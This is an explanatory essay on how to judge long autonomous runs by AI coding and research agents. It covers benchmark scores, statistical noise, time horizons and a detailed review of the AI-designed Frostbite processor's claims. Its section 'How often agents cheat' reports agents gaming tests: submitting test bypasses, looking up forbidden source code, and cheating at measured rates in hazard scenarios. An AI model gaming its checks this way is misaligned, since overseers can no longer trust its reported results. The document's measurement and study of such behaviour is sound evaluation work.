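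**FrontierSWE** started in April 2026 with 17 tasks. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents worked on each for 11 hours on average and solved almost none. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September version, which has 34 tasks and a 20-hour limit. One task is to rewrite git in the programming language Zig. Each model gets five attempts per task in the same minimal harness. Each attempt earns between 0 and 100%, and the main score is the average. A partly working git can therefore presumably earn some credit, whereas SWE-Marathon would give it none.

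*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its manual, but not its source code. The agent has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to SQLite, FFmpeg and the C compiler TinyCC. The agent can run the original, but has no internet access and at most six hours. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, then compare the two versions.

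The main score is the share of programs for which the new version passes every test. In May 2026, all nine models tested scored zero. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The standard is very strict. Even a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all only 46% of the time. Snorkel AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI models, mentions in an interview with Yang that a GPT model scored above zero soon after the launch.

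Yang and colleagues also looked for signs that models were reproducing code they remembered, as Claude is suspected of doing when it wrote its C compiler. They made each model use a different language from the original program's. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose for all three GPT models and barely changed for the others. If every model had relied heavily on copying, scores would probably have fallen more widely. But a model can translate code it remembers, so the test doesn't rule out copying.

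### Rankings that change with the test

In July 2026, Kimi published scores for six models on all three benchmarks, using the original version of FrontierSWE:

| Model | FrontierSWE | SWE-Marathon | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.6 | 35.0 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.2 | 42.0 | 77.8 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 71.3 | 39.0 | 77.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.3 | 13.0 | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.7 | 40.0 | 71.9 |
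| GPT 5.5 | 64.9 | 14.0 | 70.8 |

In July, Fable 5 led on FrontierSWE but came fourth on SWE-Marathon, where K3 was first. These scores predate FrontierSWE's second version, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't show which models lead now.

The columns also measure different things. The SWE-Marathon column gives the share of successful runs. The ProgramBench column almost certainly gives the average share of tests passed, since no model had fully rebuilt any program two months earlier. The FrontierSWE column gives a "dominance score", which Moonshot recomputed from the raw results after adding its own results. That suggests the score depends on how a model did compared with the others, so 86.6 doesn't mean that Fable 5 completed 87% of the work.

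Some of the reordering is probably chance. Desai and colleagues estimate the standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ runs as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The SWE-Marathon scores are all whole percentages, which fits 100 runs per model. If so, K3's 42% has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the 7-point gap between K3 and Fable 5 is only about one standard error of the difference, so luck could easily explain it. The 25-point gap between GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT 5.5 is about four standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the 100 runs cover only 20 tasks, and different models might do better on another 20.

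The harnesses also differed. For SWE-Marathon, Moonshot ran K3, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT 5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. For ProgramBench, it ran K3 in its own harness and took the other models' scores from other sources. K3's 0.2-point lead over GPT 5.6 Sol there is therefore a difference between Moonshot's own result and one that someone else obtained with a different harness.

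The harness affects some scores more than others. On DeepSWE, a separate benchmark, K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in a plain one. But *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT models scored 4% to 25% higher in OpenAI's own harness than in a plain one. The harness can also change how much work a model does. In the SWE-Marathon runs, GPT-5.5 used a median of 4.8 million tokens in Codex and 0.4 million in a simpler harness.

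The same model can get different scores in a harness of the same name. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored below 30% in Desai and colleagues' June results but 40% in Moonshot's table a month later. That gap of at least 10 points is larger than the one between first and fourth place in July. The effort setting, the harness version, changes to the tasks or luck could all have contributed.

### 153 runs at one task

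The largest public study of variation between very long runs is *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the AI company Prime Intellect. It describes 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting more than eight days. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and had to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, while the best human recipe needs 2,600.

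To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points. A script that the agent couldn't edit accepted the claim only if the average result beat the target by a small margin, which luck alone would achieve about once in a thousand tries. Some of the results:

| Model and harness | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
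| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record. But after 24 hours, two runs by the same model in the same harness were about 54 steps apart. Chance could therefore explain the 35-step difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point, as well as the 10-step difference between K3's two harnesses. It is very unlikely to explain the 224-step difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

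Most models had at least three runs, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising one after the first day. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of three would be about 40 steps better than the model's average. This selection affects the absolute figures more than the ranking, because most models got the same treatment. Unequal running times also affect the final results, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal output.

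The main finding is that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas and differed mostly in how well they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, or mistook a bug in their own code for a flaw in the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to old ideas when the recipe changed. K3 removed two techniques that had produced an earlier record, because a later change had made them useless.

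In 42 runs, the agent discovered that the same recipe from the same starting point gives slightly different results each time, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. This information was deliberately left out of the instructions. The variation is much smaller than the variation between starting points, and an agent that knows this can detect smaller improvements without using more compute by comparing two recipes from the same starting point.

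No run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect isn't sure whether that reflects a limit of the models or of the task, which rewards many small improvements to a known recipe. Like kernel optimisation, the task has a clear numerical goal, so the result may apply better to kernel work than to work with a vaguer goal.

### Machine time and human time

Kimi K3 worked on its chip for 48 hours. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. K3's 48 hours are machine time, so the two figures do not show that K3 was ahead.

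METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%, so a model with a 27-hour horizon would fail about half of 27-hour tasks. If $\beta$ is 1, the same model would succeed on 75% of nine-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks. It would have at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take a person less than seven hours.

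The estimate needs tasks long enough for models to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build harder ones as models improved. The 27-hour figure comes from new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were about one hour in March 2025, and METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

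An agent can take much less or much more time than a person would on the same task. SWE-Marathon allows at most 10 hours for tasks that take experts at least 40. But the agent that spent 62 hours trying to match FlashAttention-3 reached half its speed, and an engineer could have installed the original in minutes. An agent may also spend most of a chip-design run waiting for layout software, and a faster computer would shorten that run without making the model more capable.

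A single success is also weak evidence of a 50% success rate. On the same curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on 9% of tasks that take a person 270 hours, so one published success could come from a task ten times the model's horizon. To place K3's chip on METR's scale, someone would have to time skilled engineers on the same specification with the same tools, then measure how often K3 succeeds. The result could be well above or well below 48 hours.

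### Success on a company's own work

OpenAI's agents finish real research tasks much less often than METR's horizons might suggest. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On the curve above, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 90% of three-hour tasks.

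The two results are compatible. METR measured its horizon on self-contained tasks with checkable answers, while a research task inside a company may depend on unwritten knowledge of the company's code or on what the person who assigned it had in mind. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the mix may be unusually hard or easy. And "unaided" is a strict standard, since a task counts as a failure if the agent needed one useful hint.

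Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Many new kernels end up in serving code, which has to work with a large existing system. Agents that optimise a kernel in isolation avoid most of that difficulty, so their results probably overstate how often an agent could finish the whole job in a company's codebase.

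### How often agents cheat

Repeated runs also show how often a model games the test, which a single run cannot. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's two models had very different rates, so the developer is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

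Agents tried some kind of shortcut in 13.8% of the SWE-Marathon runs, and in 10.2% they submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the tests. The verifiers rejected all 132 of those submissions. The true rate could be higher, because the audit relied on traces in the logs. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

These rates depend on the test as well as the model. When Yang and colleagues repeated ProgramBench with internet access, a majority of nine AI judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks, usually for looking up the original source code, although the instructions forbade cheating. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models. The researchers concluded that blocking the internet was safer than detecting cheating afterwards.

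A low rate still matters over many runs. At Gray Swan's rates, 100 runs of each model on similar scenarios would include about one case of cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra and about 51 by Grok 4.7.

### Longer tasks, quality and upkeep

Even a 20-hour limit excludes many of the runs developers publish. Carlini's agents worked for two weeks and Cursor's kernel system for three. In Prime Intellect's results, Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the following week, so a 24-hour benchmark would have recorded only about half of its improvement. GPT-5.5's best run gained nothing after the first day, but that run ended soon afterwards.

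Tests also tend to measure whether software works, not how good it is. Models in the ProgramBench study often put a whole program into one file with long functions, unlike the human-written originals. Yang told Snorkel AI that reaching 80% this way would be meaningful, "but we can ask more out of the models".

Some benchmarks try to measure quality. For several of SWE-Marathon's web applications, a separate agent opens the finished product in a browser and uses it as a person would. One copy of the chat program Slack passed all its server tests, but the browser agent couldn't get past the registration window. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that goes further by grading whether a maintainer would accept the code, as well as whether it passes tests. Maintainers of open-source projects selected the tasks by hand.

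How easy code is to maintain is harder to test, because a design may cause trouble only when someone needs to change it. Most coding benchmarks give the agent a fixed codebase, often one that people designed, and stop after a single change. Snorkel AI describes SlopCodeBench, in which agents have to keep extending their own code and either keep their early design decisions or redo them. A compiler version could require agents to support a new processor or language feature every few days and count how many old tests break each time. Carlini's agents ran into this kind of breakage late in their project.

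## Judging a new demonstration step by step

Most announcements of long runs don't include repeated trials or a shared benchmark, so readers have to judge them from whatever the developer publishes. Eight questions cover most of what matters. Questions about the product come first because it makes little sense to ask how independently an agent worked before knowing what it made.

1. What exactly did the run produce? A finished file that others can run or inspect raises confidence. An account that blurs the difference between a plan, a simulation and a product lowers it.
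2. What did it borrow? Confidence rises if the developer lists the existing code, tools and ideas, and falls if "from scratch" turns out to cover only part of the work.
3. Who checked the result, and by what test? The right test differs for kernels, compilers and chips, but one that outsiders wrote or ran always counts for more than one from the team or agents that made the product.
4. Could the agent see or influence the test? Hidden tests on a separate machine raise confidence, while tests that the agent could edit or practise on lower it.
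5. What was the baseline? The best answer is a named, well-tuned alternative that people really use. An unnamed or untuned one makes any speed-up hard to interpret.
6. What did people contribute? A full record of human help raises confidence in the account, even if there was a lot of help. The word "autonomous" without such a record should lower it.
7. How many attempts were there? A stated number that includes the failures raises confidence, and one success from an unknown number of tries lowers it.
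8. Can an outsider repeat it? Published code, prompts and tests raise confidence, and a secret component that the result depends on lowers it.

Some projects show what good answers look like. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026), an agent searching for a better chip design can use the scoring function in its own programs, but an outside evaluator rescores every design. This prevents the agent from faking a score, though it could still exploit an error in the scoring formula. Hsu reports four runs, all with public models and open-source tools, so others can try to repeat them. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* goes further, with proofs that anyone can replay, metered costs and an error log from which nothing can be deleted.

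### Frostbite: what the agents produced

Architect Labs announced Frostbite, its general-purpose processor, on 18 November 2026. *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) claims 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. The company says its AI systems worked on everything from the instruction set and compiler to the RTL and the final layout.

Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets. An ordinary program is a list of instructions that read and write shared memory, so a fast processor spends area and power working out which instructions depend on each other. An interaction net makes these dependencies explicit. The program is a graph of small nodes, each with one connection called its principal port. When two nodes are connected through their principal ports, the hardware replaces the pair with new nodes according to a fixed rule. Each node has only one principal port, so these pairs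 never overlap, and the hardware can rewrite them in any order, or all at once, and get the same answer.

Architect Labs gives the example of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard. The net needs 3,183 rewrites, and the longest chain that must run in sequence is 262 rewrites, so on average about 12 can happen at once. That doesn't make the program 12 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, because a rewrite may do less work than an ordinary instruction.

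The chip divides the work among small processing tiles. An idle tile takes work from its neighbours, or powers down if they have none to spare. According to PC Format's *AI zaprojektowało zupełnie nowy procesor* (2026), this removes the need for a central scheduler.

The agents produced a chip layout, which has not been made into a physical chip. Faisal reports that the layout uses a 7-nanometre process and that the clock rate fell from 800 MHz at synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout. A factory could make the chip only if the agents used that factory's design kit.

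### What Frostbite borrowed

The agents that worked on Frostbite had existing ideas to start from, even though Architect Labs says it designed Frostbite with "zero architectural priors". TechSpot explains that the agents had no starting design. But interaction nets date from 1990, and Frostbite's programs are written in Vine, a language from the start-up Tendrils Compute. Tendrils is also designing a general-purpose computer around interaction nets, according to the investment site f4.fund.

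People had also argued for such hardware before Frostbite. By April 2025 the blogger nilscrm had argued that interaction nets need a custom architecture, because ordinary caches work poorly with the way the nets use memory. Another programmer, franchufranchu, made a similar argument against shared memory in *inet processor*. Frostbite's agents began by reading research papers and benchmarks, so they could easily have come across these arguments.

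TechSpot reports that nobody had asked for the feature that lets idle tiles take work from busy ones. The technique may be new in this kind of chip, but software schedulers have used it since the 1990s. Human architects borrow ideas too, and borrowing doesn't make the processor worse, but it does weaken the claim that AI "discovered" the architecture. The agents' new contribution is more likely to be how they turned a known idea into tiles, a compiler and a layout.

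### The 25 test programs

Architect Labs tested Frostbite on programs from five groups, ranging from highly parallel to strictly sequential. The agents could use ten of them for tuning, including matrix multiplication, merge sort and the SHA-256 hash function.

The lead of 6.02 times on those ten fell to 3.83 on the 15 that the agents hadn't seen, as Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, also reports. The headline figure is the geometric mean over all 25:

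$$\left(6.02^{10} \times 3.83^{15}\right)^{1/25} \approx 4.59$$

Tuning may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets contain different kinds of work. Highly parallel programs, which should suit Frostbite best, make up 3 of the 10 tuned programs and 3 of the other 15. Running an early version of the design on both sets would show how much of the gap existed before the tuning.

The post's summary refers to 25 "initially chosen" workloads, but according to the description further down, the company added five of the 15 unseen ones later. These five include a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and LZ4 decompression. They make the test more realistic if nobody had tried them on Frostbite before choosing them. A separate average for these five would be useful.

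Three of the programs follow SPLASH-2, an established set of parallel benchmarks, but use problems a 64th of the original size. Architect Labs says the normal sizes don't suit exploratory work. The reduction could matter a lot, because a 512 by 512 matrix of eight-byte numbers takes up 2 MB, while one with a 64th as many entries takes up 32 KB and fits in the fastest cache of many ordinary cores. Problems that small barely test how either processor handles data from main memory. They don't necessarily favour Frostbite, since they also offer less parallel work.

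### The proofs and their specification

An efficiency lead matters only if the answers are right. Verkor could check its RISC-V processor against Spike, but Frostbite's instruction set is new, so there is no outside reference to check it against. Faisal reports that the team built its own specification language, ASL, and used it to write Arcmodel, a model of the whole system.

The verification also involved formal proofs, which are only as good as the specification behind them. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof that a complex processor behaves as a simpler description says it should. Because there were two descriptions to compare, the agents found that the specification of the complex core allowed behaviour that the simpler description ruled out, and they proposed the correct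 fix.

An outsider could test Frostbite in a similar way. Vine programs also run on ordinary computers, using software that Tendrils wrote, so differential testing could run thousands of random Vine programs on both Frostbite and that software and compare the results. Agreement would be better evidence than another proof based on Architect Labs' own model, because Tendrils' software would be less likely than that model to share a mistake with Frostbite.

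### The unnamed core

Architect Labs describes the baseline as a modern "superscalar" processor, meaning it can start more than one instruction per clock cycle. The baseline can start two, and only in program order. TechSpot calls it modest and compares it to the small cores that phones use for background tasks.

The baseline core is modest in speed, but it's a reasonable choice for comparing efficiency. Large cores that reorder instructions are faster but usually use more energy per instruction, so beating them on performance per watt would often be easier. The more serious problem is that Architect Labs won't name the core, citing legal reasons, so outsiders can't check whether it had suitable cache sizes, clock rate and compiler settings.

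The published figures do allow a rough check on what the company is claiming. Faisal gives an area of 0.792 square millimetres for four Frostbite tiles with their shared cache, and 0.895 for the reference core. The company also claims 8.77 times the performance per unit of area. If all these figures describe the same tests,

$$\text{speed ratio} = 8.77 \times \frac{0.792}{0.895} \approx 7.8$$

$$\text{power ratio} = \frac{7.8}{4.59} \approx 1.7$$

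The four tiles would be nearly eight times as fast as the reference core and use 1.7 times as much power. Each tile would do almost twice the reference core's work in less than a quarter of its area. This claim is much bolder than the headline, so the reference core's settings matter more.

Frostbite's advantage also depends on its own clock rate. If the speed figures assume 800 MHz and the chip runs at 500 MHz, the advantage per unit of area falls from 8.77 to about 5.5. The advantage per watt would change much less, because a slower clock also reduces power.

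All the power figures come from models. Suppose Frostbite turned out to be 20% slower than predicted and used 50% more power, while the estimate for the reference core was accurate. The lead on unseen programs would shrink to

$$3.83 \times \frac{0.8}{1.5} \approx 2.0$$

So the lead could survive fairly large errors in the power model. An unfair set-up for the reference core is probably the greater risk.

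A gain this large would also be unusual for AI agents. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) has agents redesign parts of a processor, such as its caches and branch predictor, and compares each result with a baseline. Of 23 scores for work on CPU cores, only five were above the baseline, and the best was 1.26 times the baseline. Those tasks leave less room for improvement than a new architecture does, so the results don't contradict Frostbite's figures, but they are a reason to want more evidence than usual.

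### People, attempts and repetition

Two human architects wrote the specification for *Redwood*. Frostbite's agents did more of the work, since they also compared possible architectures and picked one. People still chose the test programs, deleted the agents' first specification, and built the language and tools the agents used.

The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* reports that Architect Labs has about 18 staff who, by the company's own count, have together sent more than 80 production chips for manufacture. Even if no person wrote any of the RTL, their experience could have shaped the run, both through the tools and through decisions about what to reject. A team without that background might get a much worse processor from the same models.

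The 58 design ideas that the agents considered all came from one project. To judge how reliably the system works, a reader would need to know how many processor projects the company started and how many it abandoned.

Outsiders can't repeat the efficiency comparison exactly while the reference core is unnamed, but they have a list of the programs and their sizes, and a project timeline. Architect Labs also plans to let anyone run programs on an FPGA version of Frostbite, which would be a good way to look for wrong answers but wouldn't show the finished chip's power or area.

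### Three verdicts on Frostbite

Frostbite is a complete design that has not been manufactured, and it is probably more efficient than one small conventional core on small programs. The best current estimate is that it is 3.83 times as efficient, with a wide margin of error. Tests on full-sized programs, a named baseline and an independent power analysis would make that figure much more credible, and measurements from a manufactured chip could settle it. The design would look worse if outsiders found that it gave wrong answers, or if most of its lead disappeared once an expert had tuned the reference core's software.

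The agents probably did most of the detailed design work, and they had more freedom than in most earlier chip projects. The evidence that they found the architecture by themselves is much weaker. It would be far stronger if logs showed that the agents proposed interaction nets unprompted and chose them over serious alternatives. If the logs showed that an employee had suggested the idea, Frostbite would be a case of agents carrying out a human plan. A second run with different target programs and a full record of human decisions would show whether the first was lucky.

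Frostbite is useful only as research so far. There is no chip to buy, and software for x86 or Arm processors won't run on it. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* estimates that Verkor's processor is no faster than a low-end laptop chip from 2011. But Verkor's processor can at least use existing RISC-V compilers. Frostbite would need working silicon and either a compiler for a common language or a customer willing to rewrite programs in Vine. Faisal reports that, according to the company, even matching the power models to real silicon would take several tape-outs. A customer with one valuable, highly parallel program might make the effort worthwhile sooner than the general market would.

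### When the questions are too strict

A company with a sound result can have good reasons to keep parts of it secret. The RTL may be its main product, and chip factories require customers to keep design kits confidential. Licences for commercial processors sometimes restrict the publication of benchmark results, which could explain why Architect Labs won't name its baseline. These reasons apply whether or not the design is good, so a missing file is only weak evidence of a fault and should usually leave the verdict open rather than make it negative.

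Architect Labs has easy ways to let others check its claim while keeping its baseline core confidential. It could run the same programs on an open-source core and publish the full comparison, or let an independent laboratory examine the confidential core under a non-disclosure agreement. If it did neither for long, doubt about the baseline would be more reasonable. OpenAI hasn't published Jalapeño's RTL either, but outside analysts have benchmarked the manufactured chip, which is more useful to a buyer than the RTL would be.

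Not every reader needs all eight answers. Someone buying a finished chip can ignore the number of failed attempts. The chapter *What the Architect Owns* describes a "commitment ladder" for chip design, on which the more serious a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be. An engineer trying Frostbite on an FPGA for an afternoon needs hardly any evidence. A company about to spend millions on a tape-out should have the baseline, the power model and the proofs checked by people who don't work for Architect Labs.
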